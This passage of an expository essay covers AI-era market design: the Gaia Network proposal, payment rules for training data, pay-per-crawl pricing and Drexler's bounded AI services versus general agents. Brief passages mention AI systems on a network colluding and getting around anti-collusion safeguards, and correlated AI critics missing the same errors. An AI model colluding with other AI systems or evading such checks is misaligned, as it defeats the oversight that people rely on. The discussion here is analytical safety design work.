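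Kaufmann and Leventov expect most of the demand to come from decision engines, programs that query many nodes to compare plans. In one of their examples, the manager of a 30,000-hectare farm in the American Midwest is considering new seeds, herbicides and a switch to regenerative methods that restore the soil. The farm's software simulates each combination, using field trials and results from other farms in the network. It estimates the next harvest, the risk of crop failure and the condition of the soil years later. In another example, a food company tests possible investments in its supply chain against different assumptions about drought and pests. If a query relied heavily on a poor model of herbicide resistance, researchers would see from the credits on offer that a better one was worth building.

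The credits could also guide research funding. To award a prize, a foundation could look up how much each study had reduced uncertainty in the rest of the network, instead of counting citations. To fund work in advance, it could use models of how credit flows through the network to predict where new data would help most. Kaufmann and Leventov compare credits to money, which people want only for what it buys, and acknowledge that funders ultimately care about progress on particular questions.

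### Whether the network would converge on the truth

Pooling knowledge is useful only if the pooled knowledge is roughly accurate. Kaufmann and Leventov give what they call a heuristic argument that it would be, in two parts that support each other. If nodes can filter out bad contributions, the network's knowledge will move towards the truth, and if the network already holds a good deal of true knowledge, this filtering takes little effort.

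Kaufmann and Leventov argue for the first part from Bayesian probability. A node takes the pool as its prior, updates on new observations and publishes the result, which becomes part of a better prior for the next node. Later observations correct earlier mistakes. This reasoning is standard, but it requires that contributions are honest, that nodes count each piece of evidence only once, and that their models don't rule out the truth. They discuss the last condition themselves. No evidence can change a belief with a probability of exactly zero, and a model that is too simple in effect assigns zero probability to everything it leaves out.

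Kaufmann and Leventov are less convincing on how nodes would detect bad contributions. Nodes would use trust models, which might use a source's past behaviour to estimate how likely its dataset is to be bogus. But these models would be on the same network, so a determined attacker could contaminate them too. Kaufmann and Leventov assert that nodes would solve this problem over time, but don't show how.

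The second part relies on the update chains. Because nodes never delete anything, a bad model adds noise but destroys no knowledge, and a node can later reduce the model's weight and recalculate. This is true of the records, but a bad model can still distort the estimates. Suppose a forger publishes a maize study with a gain of 30% and claims a standard deviation of only 1. Precision weighting gives the study a large weight because of this claimed precision, and the pooled gain rises from 10.8% to 25.4%. Removing the forgery restores 10.8% exactly, but a node has to identify it first, and the raw data are private. An audit of the signed record would show that the forger ran the stated calculation, but not whether the maize trial took place. Kaufmann and Leventov acknowledge that keeping data private creates problems of trust, and leave these for a later article.

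The remaining steps are assertions. Kaufmann and Leventov expect more numerous and varied bad models to make the network more robust, as exposure to germs strengthens an immune system. They also expect accuracy to attract contributors, who would make the network more accurate still. This could just as well work in reverse, since a small network that few people trust would attract few honest contributors and have little true knowledge for detecting forgeries. *Gaia Network* cites extensive indirect evidence for convergence and notes that direct evidence was still to come.

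It also leaves several technical questions open. Passing messages between nodes may not be enough to assign credit correctly and to free nodes from trapped priors, which are beliefs so strong that the holder discounts any evidence against them, so the network might need a more elaborate method of tracing who contributed what. Kaufmann and Leventov have general principles for stopping AI systems on the network from colluding, but no finished mechanism. They also leave open whether to admit general AI systems at all, since these might get around any safeguards against collusion.

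Karl Friston and colleagues (2024), in *Federated inference and belief sharing*, used the same free-energy mathematics to study a simpler version of the problem. They imagine animals that watch for predators in different directions and tell one another what they believe they have seen. In their simulations, artificial agents with different views of a scene reduced their uncertainty by sharing beliefs, and learned the language they needed to do so. These agents had a common model of their world and did not pay one another. Gaia's nodes would have different models and different owners, some with reasons to lie, so the simulations support sharing beliefs more than selling them.

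### Who would join first

Agustín Covarrubias spent about two hours with the proposal and was deeply sceptical. Covarrubias objected that it would require scientists to change how they plan, fund and publish research, and businesses to adopt a complicated system for their own decisions, all before AI became dangerous. Most scientists barely know Bayesian methods, Covarrubias argued, and few would retrain to join a network that had little to offer at the start. Covarrubias also thought the plan resembled many cryptocurrency plans in offering an ambitious technology for remaking society but no practical route to adoption. Covarrubias asked, too, why companies building general AI would want to develop their systems this way.

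Leventov agreed that overall success and uptake by human users were both unlikely, but added that AI tools could make nodes much cheaper to build. The network also faced a cold start problem, because it would be valuable only once others had joined. Leventov replied that persuading the first few users would be by far the hardest, though they could benefit from planning with explicit models even before a network existed. Leventov expected that once enough organisations planned this way, the gains from sharing would be so large that something like Gaia would emerge almost by default.

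Covarrubias answered that this relied on many hidden premises. One must be that the gains from sharing outweigh the harm of revealing conclusions to competitors, and a food company planning its purchases might well dispute that. In the discussion under *Gaia Network*, the reply to another sceptic conceded that joining a nearly empty network would bring little or no advantage. It recommended building useful applications separately, as start-ups, and agreeing on a shared protocol once they had something worth exchanging. Under this plan, the market would come last, and the early stages would look much like ordinary software businesses.

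Leventov had no firm answer on whether AI companies would use the approach, but suggested that they might become convinced it was safe or come under economic or other pressure to adopt it. Leventov added that every plan for AI safety faces the same collective action problem. That is probably true, but it gives no particular reason to expect companies to choose this plan. Covarrubias accepted some of the replies but still doubted that the project was feasible, and thought that a convincing minimal product could settle the question about the gains from sharing.

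### The Fangorn prototype and later work

Kaufmann's company, Digital Gaia, had already built a prototype called Fangorn in the first half of 2023 to address a problem with paying for conservation. Donors and buyers of carbon credits want to know how much good a project has done, but according to Kaufmann the available measuring systems are closed, so outsiders cannot check why a system assumes that a hectare captured a certain amount of carbon. He blames this lack of trustworthy measurement for low investment in conservation.

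Each Fangorn node represented one piece of land. It selected a suitable model and data, estimated the state of the land, predicted how it would change and, if the model allowed, recommended what to do. It then shared its conclusions with other nodes. Digital Gaia developed the demonstration with partners including Savimbo, which manages community-led farming and conservation projects in Colombia. The language model GPT-4 helped turn expert interviews, scientific papers and field reports into a probabilistic program. The program combined the projects' own reports with public satellite images and produced an assessment that investors, donors and scientists could trace to its sources.

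Fangorn included neither trading based on free energy nor a full set of trust models. Kaufmann considered both unnecessary for a small, controlled pilot but relevant for wider use. The pilot therefore tested shared modelling among cooperative partners, but not the market. Kaufmann reported that Fangorn worked so well that its users kept asking for a finished product. Digital Gaia did not build one because it lacked the money. *Gaia Network* gives no figures on how accurate Fangorn's predictions were or how much nodes gained from one another's data.

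In 2023, Digital Gaia's *GaiaHub* was a public library of farming models built on the Fangorn engine. Its goal was to help a billion farmers. It had one working environment for testing models, based on data from an indoor hemp farm in Virginia, and listed environments for outdoor farming and agroforestry as planned. Contributors had to cite a source for every assumption, preferably a dataset, otherwise a published paper, and as a last resort written advice from a named expert.

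In their 2023 proposal, Kaufmann and Leventov deferred the case for the accounting system to a complete paper that they said was coming soon. In February 2025, Walters and colleagues, including Kaufmann, still cited the two original forum posts as the description of the protocol. For their own study, they simulated a road with 24 cars and gave some of the cars a gatekeeper, a program that can override the driver. Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures and averaged its estimate of the risk with those of nearby gatekeepers. If the average was too high, it switched its car from aggressive to defensive driving.

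Walters and colleagues ran each configuration 1,200 times. They focused on 12 of the cars, and tried gatekeepers in four of them and then in all 12. With four, there were slightly fewer crashes than when all 12 cars always drove aggressively. With 12, crashes stayed close to the always-defensive level for the first half of each run, while the cars drove nearly as fast as aggressive ones. The gatekeepers could observe everything relevant, so they dropped the uncertainty terms from their measure, leaving ordinary expected utility. No car had private information to sell. The study therefore supports sharing risk estimates among cooperating programs, but has little bearing on whether free energy would work as a currency.

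In *Gaia*, a talk for a seminar series on AI safety, Kaufmann presented the network as a crowdsourced way to check the plans of AI agents. Kaufmann listed tracking contributions and assigning credit for them among the main design challenges. In July 2025, Gaia Lab, the research group Walters belongs to, was still planning to establish a protocol for communication between models.

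## Data markets that pay the people who supply the data

The Gaia Network would give credit to anyone who runs a useful model. But much of the data that AI systems use comes from people who run no model and never agreed to sell their data, such as people who write web pages and customers of online platforms. Michael Jordan, a computer scientist and statistician, and several groups of economists have studied markets that would pay these suppliers.

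### Chatbots and the old bargain over traffic

Jordan argues that comparing a language model to a culture is just as accurate as comparing it to a single mind, because it draws on the writing, opinions and creative work of a vast number of people. Those people are producers as well as consumers, and Jordan thinks designers of AI systems have neglected what these contributors get in return.

Under an informal bargain, website owners let search engines copy their pages for free, and the search engines sent them visitors in return. AI companies also take the content for free, but their chatbots answer questions directly, so users have less reason to visit the pages. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that traffic to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell significantly after ChatGPT appeared. It also cites a field experiment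 in which Google's AI summaries diverted visitors from the publishers whose pages they summarised.

Jordan's comparison is a good description of where a language model's knowledge comes from, but it does not show that a market would pay the contributors well. Jordan says that many existing internet markets fail to reward creators, partly because their builders gave little thought to payment rules. His wider programme includes contracts that make sellers bet on the quality of their goods, and prediction-powered inference, which corrects a large model's estimates with local measurements.

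### A three-way market for music

Jordan's main example of better rules is a market for recorded music. On an ordinary streaming service, musicians upload songs, an algorithm recommends them to listeners, and the platform earns money from subscriptions or advertising. Musicians and listeners have no direct connection, and the platform has a weak incentive to pay the musicians.

Jordan's design adds brands, which need music for their products and advertising. When a brand wants a song, a machine learning model picks one that suits the brand's image and customers, and the artist is paid at that moment. The system then measures how the audience reacts. Other brands can see the reaction, and those that want to reach the same audience have a reason to approach the artist.

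The company United Masters uses this design. Jordan sits on its board and advised it on the market. He reports that it has signed more than 1.5 million musicians and that its customers include the National Basketball Association and the audio company Bose. He does not report how much a typical musician earns, which would be a better test of whether the design works.

### Users, platforms and data buyers

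Some suppliers receive a service for their data instead of money. Fallah, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *On Three-Layer Data Markets*, model a market in which a user gives data to platforms, such as a payment company, and the platforms sell the data to a buyer, such as an advertiser. Platforms can protect the user's privacy by adding random noise to the data before selling it. The game has four stages:

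1. Each platform decides whether to operate and how much noise to add.
2. The user decides which platforms to join.
3. The platforms set their prices.
4. The buyer decides which platforms' data to buy.

Fallah and colleagues measure information by how much it reduces the average squared error of an estimate. The payoffs are:

user = information given to platforms − α × information that reaches the buyer

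platform = information from the user + payment from the buyer − cost of the service

buyer = β × information received − payments

The user benefits from sharing data with a platform because this improves the service. α is how much the user minds the buyer learning about them, and β is how much the buyer values what it learns. In this model, each platform the user joins learns an amount worth 0.5. A platform that costs less than 0.5 to run can therefore survive without selling data, while one that costs more needs the income from sales.

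Fallah and colleagues solve the game by working backwards. In the last two stages, each platform charges the buyer for whatever its data add to the other platforms' data. Since less noisy data fetch a higher price, platforms add only as much noise as they need to keep the user. This leaves the user with a payoff of zero, the same as joining no platform. The result holds for users who care strongly about privacy, when β is high enough to support every platform or so low that only the low-cost platforms operate.

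Suppose α is 2.5, β is 1, and what each platform learns has a correlation of 0.8 with what the buyer wants to know. With a single platform, the buyer learns 0.2. The user gains 0.5 from the service and loses 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 in privacy, for a payoff of zero. The platform charges the buyer 0.2, so the buyer gains nothing either. With two platforms, the buyer learns 0.4, and the user's payoff is 1 − 2.5 × 0.4, which is again zero. But the buyer could learn 0.25 from either platform alone, so each can charge only for the 0.15 it adds. The buyer therefore pays 0.3 for information worth 0.4. Competition between platforms helps the buyer but not the user, even though the user is free to choose between platforms based on privacy.

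Regulation can improve the user's position. In the table, the two platforms cost 0.4 and 0.55 to run. The minimum noise has a variance of 8.7, compared with 0.56 without a rule.

| Rule | Platforms that operate | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Both | 0 |
| Ban on selling data | Only the cheaper one | 0.50 |
| Minimum noise for both | Both | 0.72 |
| Ban for the cheaper one, minimum noise for the other | Both | 0.85 |

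A ban protects the user's privacy completely, but the higher-cost platform closes and the user loses its service. If both platforms cost less than 0.5, a ban would be the best rule and the user would get 1. Fallah and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for any number of platforms. When some platforms need the income and the buyer values the data highly enough, a noise requirement is better for the user than a ban. Banning sales by the low-cost platforms and requiring noise from the high-cost ones is better still.

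A regulator would have to know each platform's costs to apply that last rule, and a platform that wants to keep selling data has reason to overstate them. The model also has a single user, so it leaves out cases in which one person's data reveal something about another. Under every rule in the table, the user gets only the service, with no share of what the buyer pays.

### Calculating each contributor's share

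To pay people a share of the money, a market has to work out how much each of them contributed. This is easy when a brand uses one song, but a language model's answer may depend on millions of documents. A standard method from game theory is the Shapley value, which Kaufmann's draft mentioned as another way to assign credit in the Gaia Network:

share of i = average over all orders of [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

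Here S is the set of contributors who come before i in a given order, and v is the value of a model trained on their data.

Suppose dataset A alone improves a model's accuracy by 6 points, dataset B alone improves it by 4, and the two together improve it by 8. The combined gain is less than 10 because the datasets overlap.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 6 | 2 |
| B, then A | 4 | 4 |
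| Average | 5 | 3 |

The shares always add up to the value of the whole, so if a buyer pays $800 for the improvement, A's owner gets $500 and B's gets $300. The calculation takes much more computation with more contributors, because it needs the value of every combination of datasets. Twenty datasets have more than a million combinations, and each would require training another model. In practice, a market would have to estimate the shares from a random sample of the orders in which the datasets could be added.

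Copying causes a more basic problem. Suppose someone copies dataset A and submits it as dataset C. The copy adds nothing to a model already trained on A, but C comes before A in half of the orders and gets A's credit in those. All three datasets now get 2.67 points. A's owner loses almost half of the original share, and B's share falls too.

A's owner could also make the copy and submit it under a false name. The owner would then collect 5.33 points in total instead of 5, at B's expense. With more copies, B's share would keep falling towards 2, which is what B adds to a model that already has A. A market can reject exact duplicates, but a lightly edited copy is harder to catch. A rule against copies should also not punish two owners who may have collected similar data honestly.

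In 2019, two research groups proposed using Shapley values for training data. Dai and colleagues point out that such methods divide the value of data that already exist, but a payment rule also affects what people will produce.

### Free use and individual property rights

The simplest rule is to let AI companies train on any data they can find, without paying for it. Its supporters argue that innovation depends on unrestricted access to data. The American doctrine of fair use, which permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work, partly supports them. Dai and colleagues describe two court decisions from 2025 that are hard to reconcile. One held that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, but not on books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The other allowed Meta to train on pirated books, though the court stressed that better evidence from the plaintiffs might have changed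 the result.

The opposite rule gives each creator the right to refuse or to name a price. In theory, creators and AI companies would then negotiate, and content would go wherever it was worth most. Critics usually reply that no company could negotiate with millions of people. Dai and colleagues argue that individual rights would give creators too little incentive even if negotiating cost nothing.

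In one model, an AI company buys content from many creators. Each piece of content is an imperfect answer to the same question, and a creator can make it more accurate with more effort. The company offers each creator a price per unit of effort, and each creator decides how much effort to put in.

Suppose a creator's work does not overlap with anyone else's, and h units of effort are worth h to the company and cost the creator h²/2. Their joint gain is largest at one unit of effort, which is worth 1 and costs 0.5, leaving a gain of 0.5. But the creator supplies h units only if the company pays h per unit, so the company pays h² in total and its profit is h − h². That profit is highest at half a unit, so the company offers a price of 0.5. The creator then supplies half the jointly best amount, and the joint gain falls to 0.375. The company prefers this because its profit is 0.25, whereas at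 a price of 1 it would be zero.

Creators who follow common trends have a smaller shortfall in effort. In a large market where everyone's work overlaps, they put in about 79% of the ideal effort, compared with 50% for the most original creators. Dai and colleagues call this gap the "originality penalty". It arises because extra effort on overlapping content is worth little even in the ideal case, so the company has less to cut. The term doesn't mean that the company pays less per unit for original work.

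In the January draft of *Market Design for AI*, Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026) attributed the shortfall to both the overlap between creators and the company's market power. In the July version, market power causes the shortfall, and overlap only determines which creators bear most of it. This suggests that creators would do better if several AI companies competed for their work.

Dai and colleagues also expect the problem to get worse. As models improve, creators who are less original rely on them more, so their work becomes more alike and is worth less as training data. The price of content falls, original creators leave, and the model stops improving however much imitative content the company buys. This result depends on the company paying everyone the same price and ignoring its future profits. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that original creators would not leave if the company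 could identify them and pay them more.

Other assumptions make the model harsher than reality. One company sets all the prices, and creators earn nothing from anyone else, so free use reduces their effort to zero. Real authors also write for readers, employers and their own reputations. The model also assumes that the company can measure effort and pay for it directly, which is plausible for computer code that has to pass tests but less so for journalism. The model therefore gives a good reason to expect underpayment when there are few buyers, but its figures of 50% and 79% are not estimates for any real market.

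### Collective bargaining and intermediaries

Data suppliers who face a powerful buyer could bargain as a group. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users form organisations to negotiate with AI companies on their behalf. These organisations would bargain over permitted uses and reporting as well as money.

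Vincent and colleagues argue that information costs little to copy, which pushes its price towards zero. In the past, legal rights and the difficulty of extracting insights from large amounts of material helped keep the price up. They expect AI to remove much of that difficulty. The gains would then go to the few firms with the scale to exploit information, and everyone else would have little reason to produce it. They find regulation and open models insufficient as alternatives, because regulators would be slow and vulnerable to lobbying, and open models may remain behind the best closed ones or need expensive hardware to be useful.

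Such organisations face legal and practical obstacles. Competitors who agree on a price may break antitrust law, so Vincent and colleagues ask governments to create explicit exemptions. A group also has little leverage if an AI company can get similar material from non-members or take it without permission. For example, a union of weather station owners could not charge much if a public agency published the same readings for free. Groups have more leverage if their material is distinctive or if they include nearly everyone in their field.

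Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that would bargain for all creators and decide how to divide the money. It resembles the societies that collect royalties for songwriters, but those exist mainly to save the cost of many separate negotiations. The intermediary would use a two-part tariff, with a price per unit of effort and a fixed payment. The unit price encourages the right amount of effort, and the fixed payment divides the gains without changing anyone's effort. The intermediary would divide the creators' share using weights based on a version of the Shapley value for continuous quantities.

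In the example of the creator with no overlap, the intermediary would set the unit price at 1 to get a full unit of effort. That price alone would leave the AI company with no profit. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, the intermediary would charge the creator a fixed fee of 0.25 and pass it back to the company. The table compares the results, assuming the intermediary costs nothing to run.

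| Rule | Effort | Creator's gain | Company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Individual property rights | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Intermediary | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The creator's gain doubles and the company loses nothing. However, the intermediary can calculate these payments only if it knows every creator's costs, effort and originality. Dai and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic and present the design as a benchmark. They also leave open whether creators would have to join, and how the intermediary would set prices once AI training had become the main use for new content. There would then be no ordinary market price to copy, which is the same objection Hayek made to central planning.

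### Setting a price for each page

Some publishers would rather sell access directly, by charging an AI company each time its crawler (a program that collects web pages) takes a page. They then have to set a price for each page. Archer, Ghili and Haghpanah (2026), in *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI*, built a pricing program called the LM Tree and tested it on 8,939 articles from HardwareLuxx, a German technology publisher.

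The LM Tree starts with two groups of articles, long reviews and short news items. It offers articles in each group at a range of prices and records only whether the buyer accepts. A language model then reads some articles that sold at high prices and some that sold at low ones, and suggests a feature that separates them. A second language model checks every article in the group for that feature, and the program splits the group in two. It searches for the best price in each half and keeps the split only if the two prices differ.

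HardwareLuxx did not charge crawlers, so Archer and colleagues had to assume what buyers would pay. They valued each article at 0.4 cents for every AI crawler visit over 30 days, which made the median article worth 2 cents. They simulated nine purchase requests for each article, or 80,451 in total. They had the program learn its prices on 7,210 articles and measured its revenue on the other 1,729.

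| Pricing method | Test revenue | Gain over a single price |
|---|---|---|
| One price for everything | $160 | – |
| Separate prices for reviews and news | $179 | 12% |
| Separate prices for the publisher's eight categories | $189 | 18% |
| LM Tree | $264 | 65% |

The final tree had only four prices. Reviews that mentioned high-end graphics cards cost 14.8 cents, and other reviews cost 8.1 cents. News about products worth at least $1,000 cost 2.3 cents, and other news cost 1.9 cents. The publisher's own categories did not capture these distinctions.

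Part of the 65% gain may come from the LM Tree's extra searches for prices. After each split, it searched again, starting from the best price so far. It charged less for every article than the program did with one price for each format, which was 26.3 cents for reviews and 2.8 cents for news. The simpler methods might also have earned more with a second search, and without that comparison it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from reading the articles.

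The assumed values are another weakness, because crawlers visited these pages for free. A company that visits a page often might stop if it had to pay, especially if other sites cover the same product. Crawlers also request different kinds of pages. News accounted for 85% of requests from OpenAI's training crawler, while reviews accounted for 73% of requests from its search crawler. A publisher could therefore charge the two crawlers different prices for the same article, which Archer and colleagues leave for future work.

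### Paid crawling and licensing by late 2026

The infrastructure for charging crawlers has developed faster than the evidence on prices. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, launched Pay Per Crawl in July 2025. A site owner sets a price and chooses which crawlers must pay it, and a crawler accepts the price as part of its web request, according to Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025). Cloudflare also announced that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they paid. The service was still in a private trial that December, when Cloudflare added a way for crawlers to find the sites that charge, according to its *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025).

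In July 2026 Cloudflare began to move from charging for crawls to charging for uses. Cloudflare's *Making AI search smarter* explains the change by noting that an AI company may crawl a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, while other pages attract many crawls and no citations. This is also a reason to doubt Archer and colleagues' use of crawler visits to measure value. But uses are harder to observe than crawls. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*, reports that the new scheme pays publishers for the uses that buyers report. Only the buyer knows how often it used a page, so it has a reason to under-report, as clients do in Drexler and Miller's storage scheme.

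Cloudflare is also testing a more general product that comes close to the market for agents that Miller and Drexler imagined. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) describes a service that lets owners use the x402 payment protocol to charge for any web page, dataset or software tool behind Cloudflare. A weather station could use it to sell rainfall readings to a farm's agent one request at a time. Cloudflare opened a waiting list in July 2026 and was running a closed trial by October.

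*Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models* (Southern, 2026) compares a Google pilot and a Microsoft marketplace with Cloudflare's schemes, and finds that they differ in how they pay, how much control owners keep and what they report to owners. Cloudflare's chief executive says OpenAI pays for hints about which pages have changed, according to *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (Southern, 2026). These hints save OpenAI from refetching pages that haven't changed.

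Large publishers mostly negotiate licences for their whole archives instead. Cloudflare counted more than 50 major agreements between publishers and AI platforms in a year, according to IT Brief New Zealand. In one well-known deal, Google reportedly agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit $60 million. Archer and colleagues think that such deals suit large owners with broadly useful content, but that negotiating them with thousands of small publishers would be impractical.

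Some crawlers are also harder for publishers to refuse than others. Google's crawler collects pages for both search and AI training, so a site that blocks it risks disappearing from search results (The Next Web, 2026). Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) reports that training accounted for 52% of the crawler requests Cloudflare could classify in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers, so it has an interest in publicising these figures. But if they are roughly right, publishers are supplying far more training data than before, while the systems that would charge for each page or use are mostly still trials.

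## Bounded AI services or one general agent

A market for data and inference needs separate buyers and sellers, and whether AI has them will depend partly on how developers divide tasks among systems. Eric Drexler, who co-wrote the 1988 papers on agoric software, later described a future in which AI consists of many services with limited tasks. Others expect one general agent to do most of the work itself, which would leave it less to buy. The two sides argue mostly about safety and performance rather than markets.

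Planning a clinical trial shows how the designs differ. Suppose a group of hospitals wants to test a new cancer drug. The standard treatment shrinks tumours in 30% of patients, and the hospitals hope the new drug will do so in 50%. They need to decide how many patients to treat, how to measure the tumours and when to pause for safety checks. All figures about this trial are invented.

### Comprehensive AI Services

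In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to picturing advanced AI as a single powerful agent with its own goals. Existing AI systems mostly perform tasks for someone, and his model of future AI, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), extends this pattern. Each AI service delivers a bounded result, such as a translated document, using bounded time and resources. No single service does everything, but together they would eventually cover every task people want done. Researchers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that can do nearly anything a person can. In a talk with the same title (Drexler, 2018), he explained that his model uses "comprehensive" in place of "general" to describe this breadth without implying that the result is an agent.

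A bounded service has a limited task, but its knowledge can be broad. A translation service would work better with knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. Some bounded services would be agents. A self-driving car, for example, plans and acts, but only to complete a journey.

The collection can keep growing because developing new services is itself a service. Drexler argues that advances in AI will gradually automate human tasks, including the tasks that make up AI research. By 2017, programs were already finding better neural network designs than people did. AI could therefore improve faster and faster without any system rewriting itself.

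Drexler's outline of AI for engineering design can also be applied to the trial. One service talks with the doctors about what they want to learn. A second turns their answers into a precise specification, which might include a 5% limit on the chance of accepting a useless drug. A third generates, simulates and scores candidate plans, using a library of past trials. Other services look for dangers and predict what patients and regulators would object to. The hospitals then choose from a short list, and an ethics committee reviews their choice. Law and ethics require human oversight in medical research, so Drexler treats it as part of the job rather than a delay.

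Something has to send each request to the right service. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as lists of numbers and measuring how closely they point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose the numbers stand for statistics, medicine and law. A request to calculate how many patients the trial needs might be (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a medical statistics service might be (0.6, 0.8, 0), which gives a similarity of 0.96. A contract-drafting service at (0, 0.28, 0.96) scores only 0.17 for the same request. Real systems use many more numbers and learn them from data. The online retailer Alibaba already used this method to match products to customers on a scale of billions. The method needs no prices, but it leaves some questions open, such as who goes first when two hospitals want the same busy service.

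Drexler concluded that general agents offered "no compelling value". A general agent that planned the trial would need the same abilities as the services, but developers would find those abilities harder to test separately inside one system. He did not claim that services would be safe. Criminals could use them, and interacting services might start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. Anyone with good enough AI development services could also use them to build a general agent.

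### Drexler's revision after language models

In 2023 Drexler reassessed his report in light of language models. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this weakened but did not defeat his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build. He also thought developers would probably build general agents, even though services had reduced the need for them. But general models help services too, because they are easy to adapt to narrow roles. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful general agents would be safer or more valuable.

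Drexler's open agency model, from the same year, still separates tasks but does not require a different kind of system for each. Some models propose plans and others criticise them. People then select a plan, and agents carry it out with set budgets and deadlines. For the trial, language models might draft twenty designs, and the hospitals would choose one. Other models would monitor the work and suggest changes. Drexler says this structure suits drug development, which takes many skills over a long period. He sees little wrong with using one agent to drive a car or play a board game, where decisions are quick and the task is narrow.

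Drexler stresses that these are roles, so the same highly capable model could fill all of them. That makes the design much easier to build from existing models, but it can weaken the checks. Suppose 10% of draft plans contain a fatal mistake and a critic misses one such mistake in five. One critic then lets through a fatal mistake in 2% of drafts. A second critic that is equally accurate and independent of the first cuts this to 0.4%. If the second critic is a copy of the first and misses the same mistakes, the figure stays at 2%. Drexler asks for diverse and independent critics for this reason, and hospitals that rent every role from one supplier might not get them.

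### Checking plans against a formal model

LessWrong's *Open Agency Architecture* credits the open agency idea to both Drexler and David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, but their versions differ considerably. Drexler relies on critics and human judgement. In December 2022, davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, proposed to rely on mathematical proof. The process has five main steps:

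1. AI services build a formal model of the relevant part of the world from scientific data, and people review it much as programmers review code.
2. Other services help people to express, in the language of that model, what they want and what they want to avoid.
3. A learning algorithm searches for policies (rules for acting) that do well in the model, while a verified simulator looks for ways in which each policy could fail.
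4. A bargaining program calculates how much each stakeholder would gain from each policy and selects a compromise.
5. The stakeholders decide, perhaps by a weighted vote, whether to put the policy into use.

The model has to allow for ignorance as well as chance, so it is a set of probability models, and a policy passes only if it meets the requirements in every one. Suppose the hospitals know only that between 1% and 5% of patients will react badly to the drug. They require the probability that three or more patients react badly before the first safety review to be below 5%. The table compares a plan that treats 40 patients before the review with one that treats 15.

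| Rate of bad reactions | Risk with 40 patients | Risk with 15 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | less than 0.1% |
| 5% | 32% | 3.6% |
| 10% (outside the model) | 78% | 18% |

The checker would accept the plan with 15 patients and reject the plan with 40, which fails if the rate is 5%. But the proof covers only the rates in the model. If the true rate is 10%, the accepted plan has a risk of 18%, so the hospitals still depend on whoever decided that 5% was the highest plausible rate.

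davidad had a far larger goal in mind than running a clinical trial. He wanted to end a period of acute risk of global catastrophe. That would take a model of much of the world accurate enough to plan with and clear enough for people to understand, a formal statement of what counts as safe, and checking methods that become practical soon enough. The proposal treats these as plausible hypotheses and argues that people will find out before deployment if one is false. One reader commented that finding a suitable policy might be as hard as building a safe AGI, and that a system able to find one would also exploit any gap in the theorem. In March 2024 davidad called the draft largely outdated and pointed readers to Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research agency ARIA.

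Kaufmann and Leventov presented the Gaia Network as a practical route to davidad's architecture, but they changed two main features. They replaced the large cycle, in which model-building is far removed from action, with many small ones. A Gaia node for one hospital's cancer ward, for example, would quickly receive data showing whether its forecasts of bad reactions were too low. They also relaxed the formal requirements, so Gaia's nodes can use approximate statistical models that scientists already know how to build, without a formal statement of everyone's preferences.

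Kaufmann and Leventov also objected to the economics of davidad's design, finding it unclear who would train and run its policies and whether it implied a planned economy. Gaia would let existing firms and regulators keep their roles and would reward people for contributing models. However, it offers a weaker guarantee, because a node has to make mistakes before it can learn from them, and in a drug trial those mistakes can injure patients.

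### The case for one general agent

Broad training is one reason to prefer a general system. A model trained on medical papers, statistics and contracts can draw on all three to plan a clinical trial. It might notice that the best way to measure tumours is unavailable at the hospital with the most patients, which a service that only calculates sample sizes would miss. Drexler accepts that broad knowledge improves narrow work, as in translation. These benefits support using a general model, but they do not settle whether it should also have open-ended goals and control of the whole project.

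A second argument for a general agent is that optimising the whole plan together gives a better result than assembling separately optimised parts. Suppose a clinical trial spends $3,000 to recruit each patient. It needs 50 patients if it uses an advanced scan costing $9,000 per patient, or 80 if it uses an ordinary scan costing $1,000. A statistics service told to use as few patients as possible would choose the advanced scan, and the trial would cost $600,000. A general agent that considered the whole plan would choose the ordinary scan and spend $320,000.

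The hospitals could also avoid this mistake by giving the statistics service both prices and telling it to minimise the total cost. Hayek thought prices were useful for this purpose. But they work less well when the parts of a task affect one another in ways that no supplier's quote includes. For instance, the advanced scan might exclude patients with pacemakers, which would slow recruitment and change which patients the results apply to. The more such interactions a task has, the stronger the case for one system that handles the whole plan.

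The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that an agent AI, which acts for itself, should with enough experience do at least as well as a tool AI, which only answers questions and leaves people to act. The agent can always choose not to act, and it does better whenever acting helps. Acting includes choosing which data to collect, how long to compute and when to consult an outside source. Gwern argues that these choices make AI better at answering questions as well as at getting things done.

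One of Gwern's examples is the clinical trial, which researchers can often stop early if they look at results as they arrive. Suppose the hospitals accept a 5% chance of approving a drug that is no better than the standard treatment, and a 10% chance of rejecting one that works as well as they hope. A fixed-size trial needs about 50 patients. If researchers instead check the evidence after every patient, they would stop after 25 to 30 on average, by a standard approximation. Stopping early does not require a general agent, because statisticians can write the stopping rule in advance and a bounded service can apply it.

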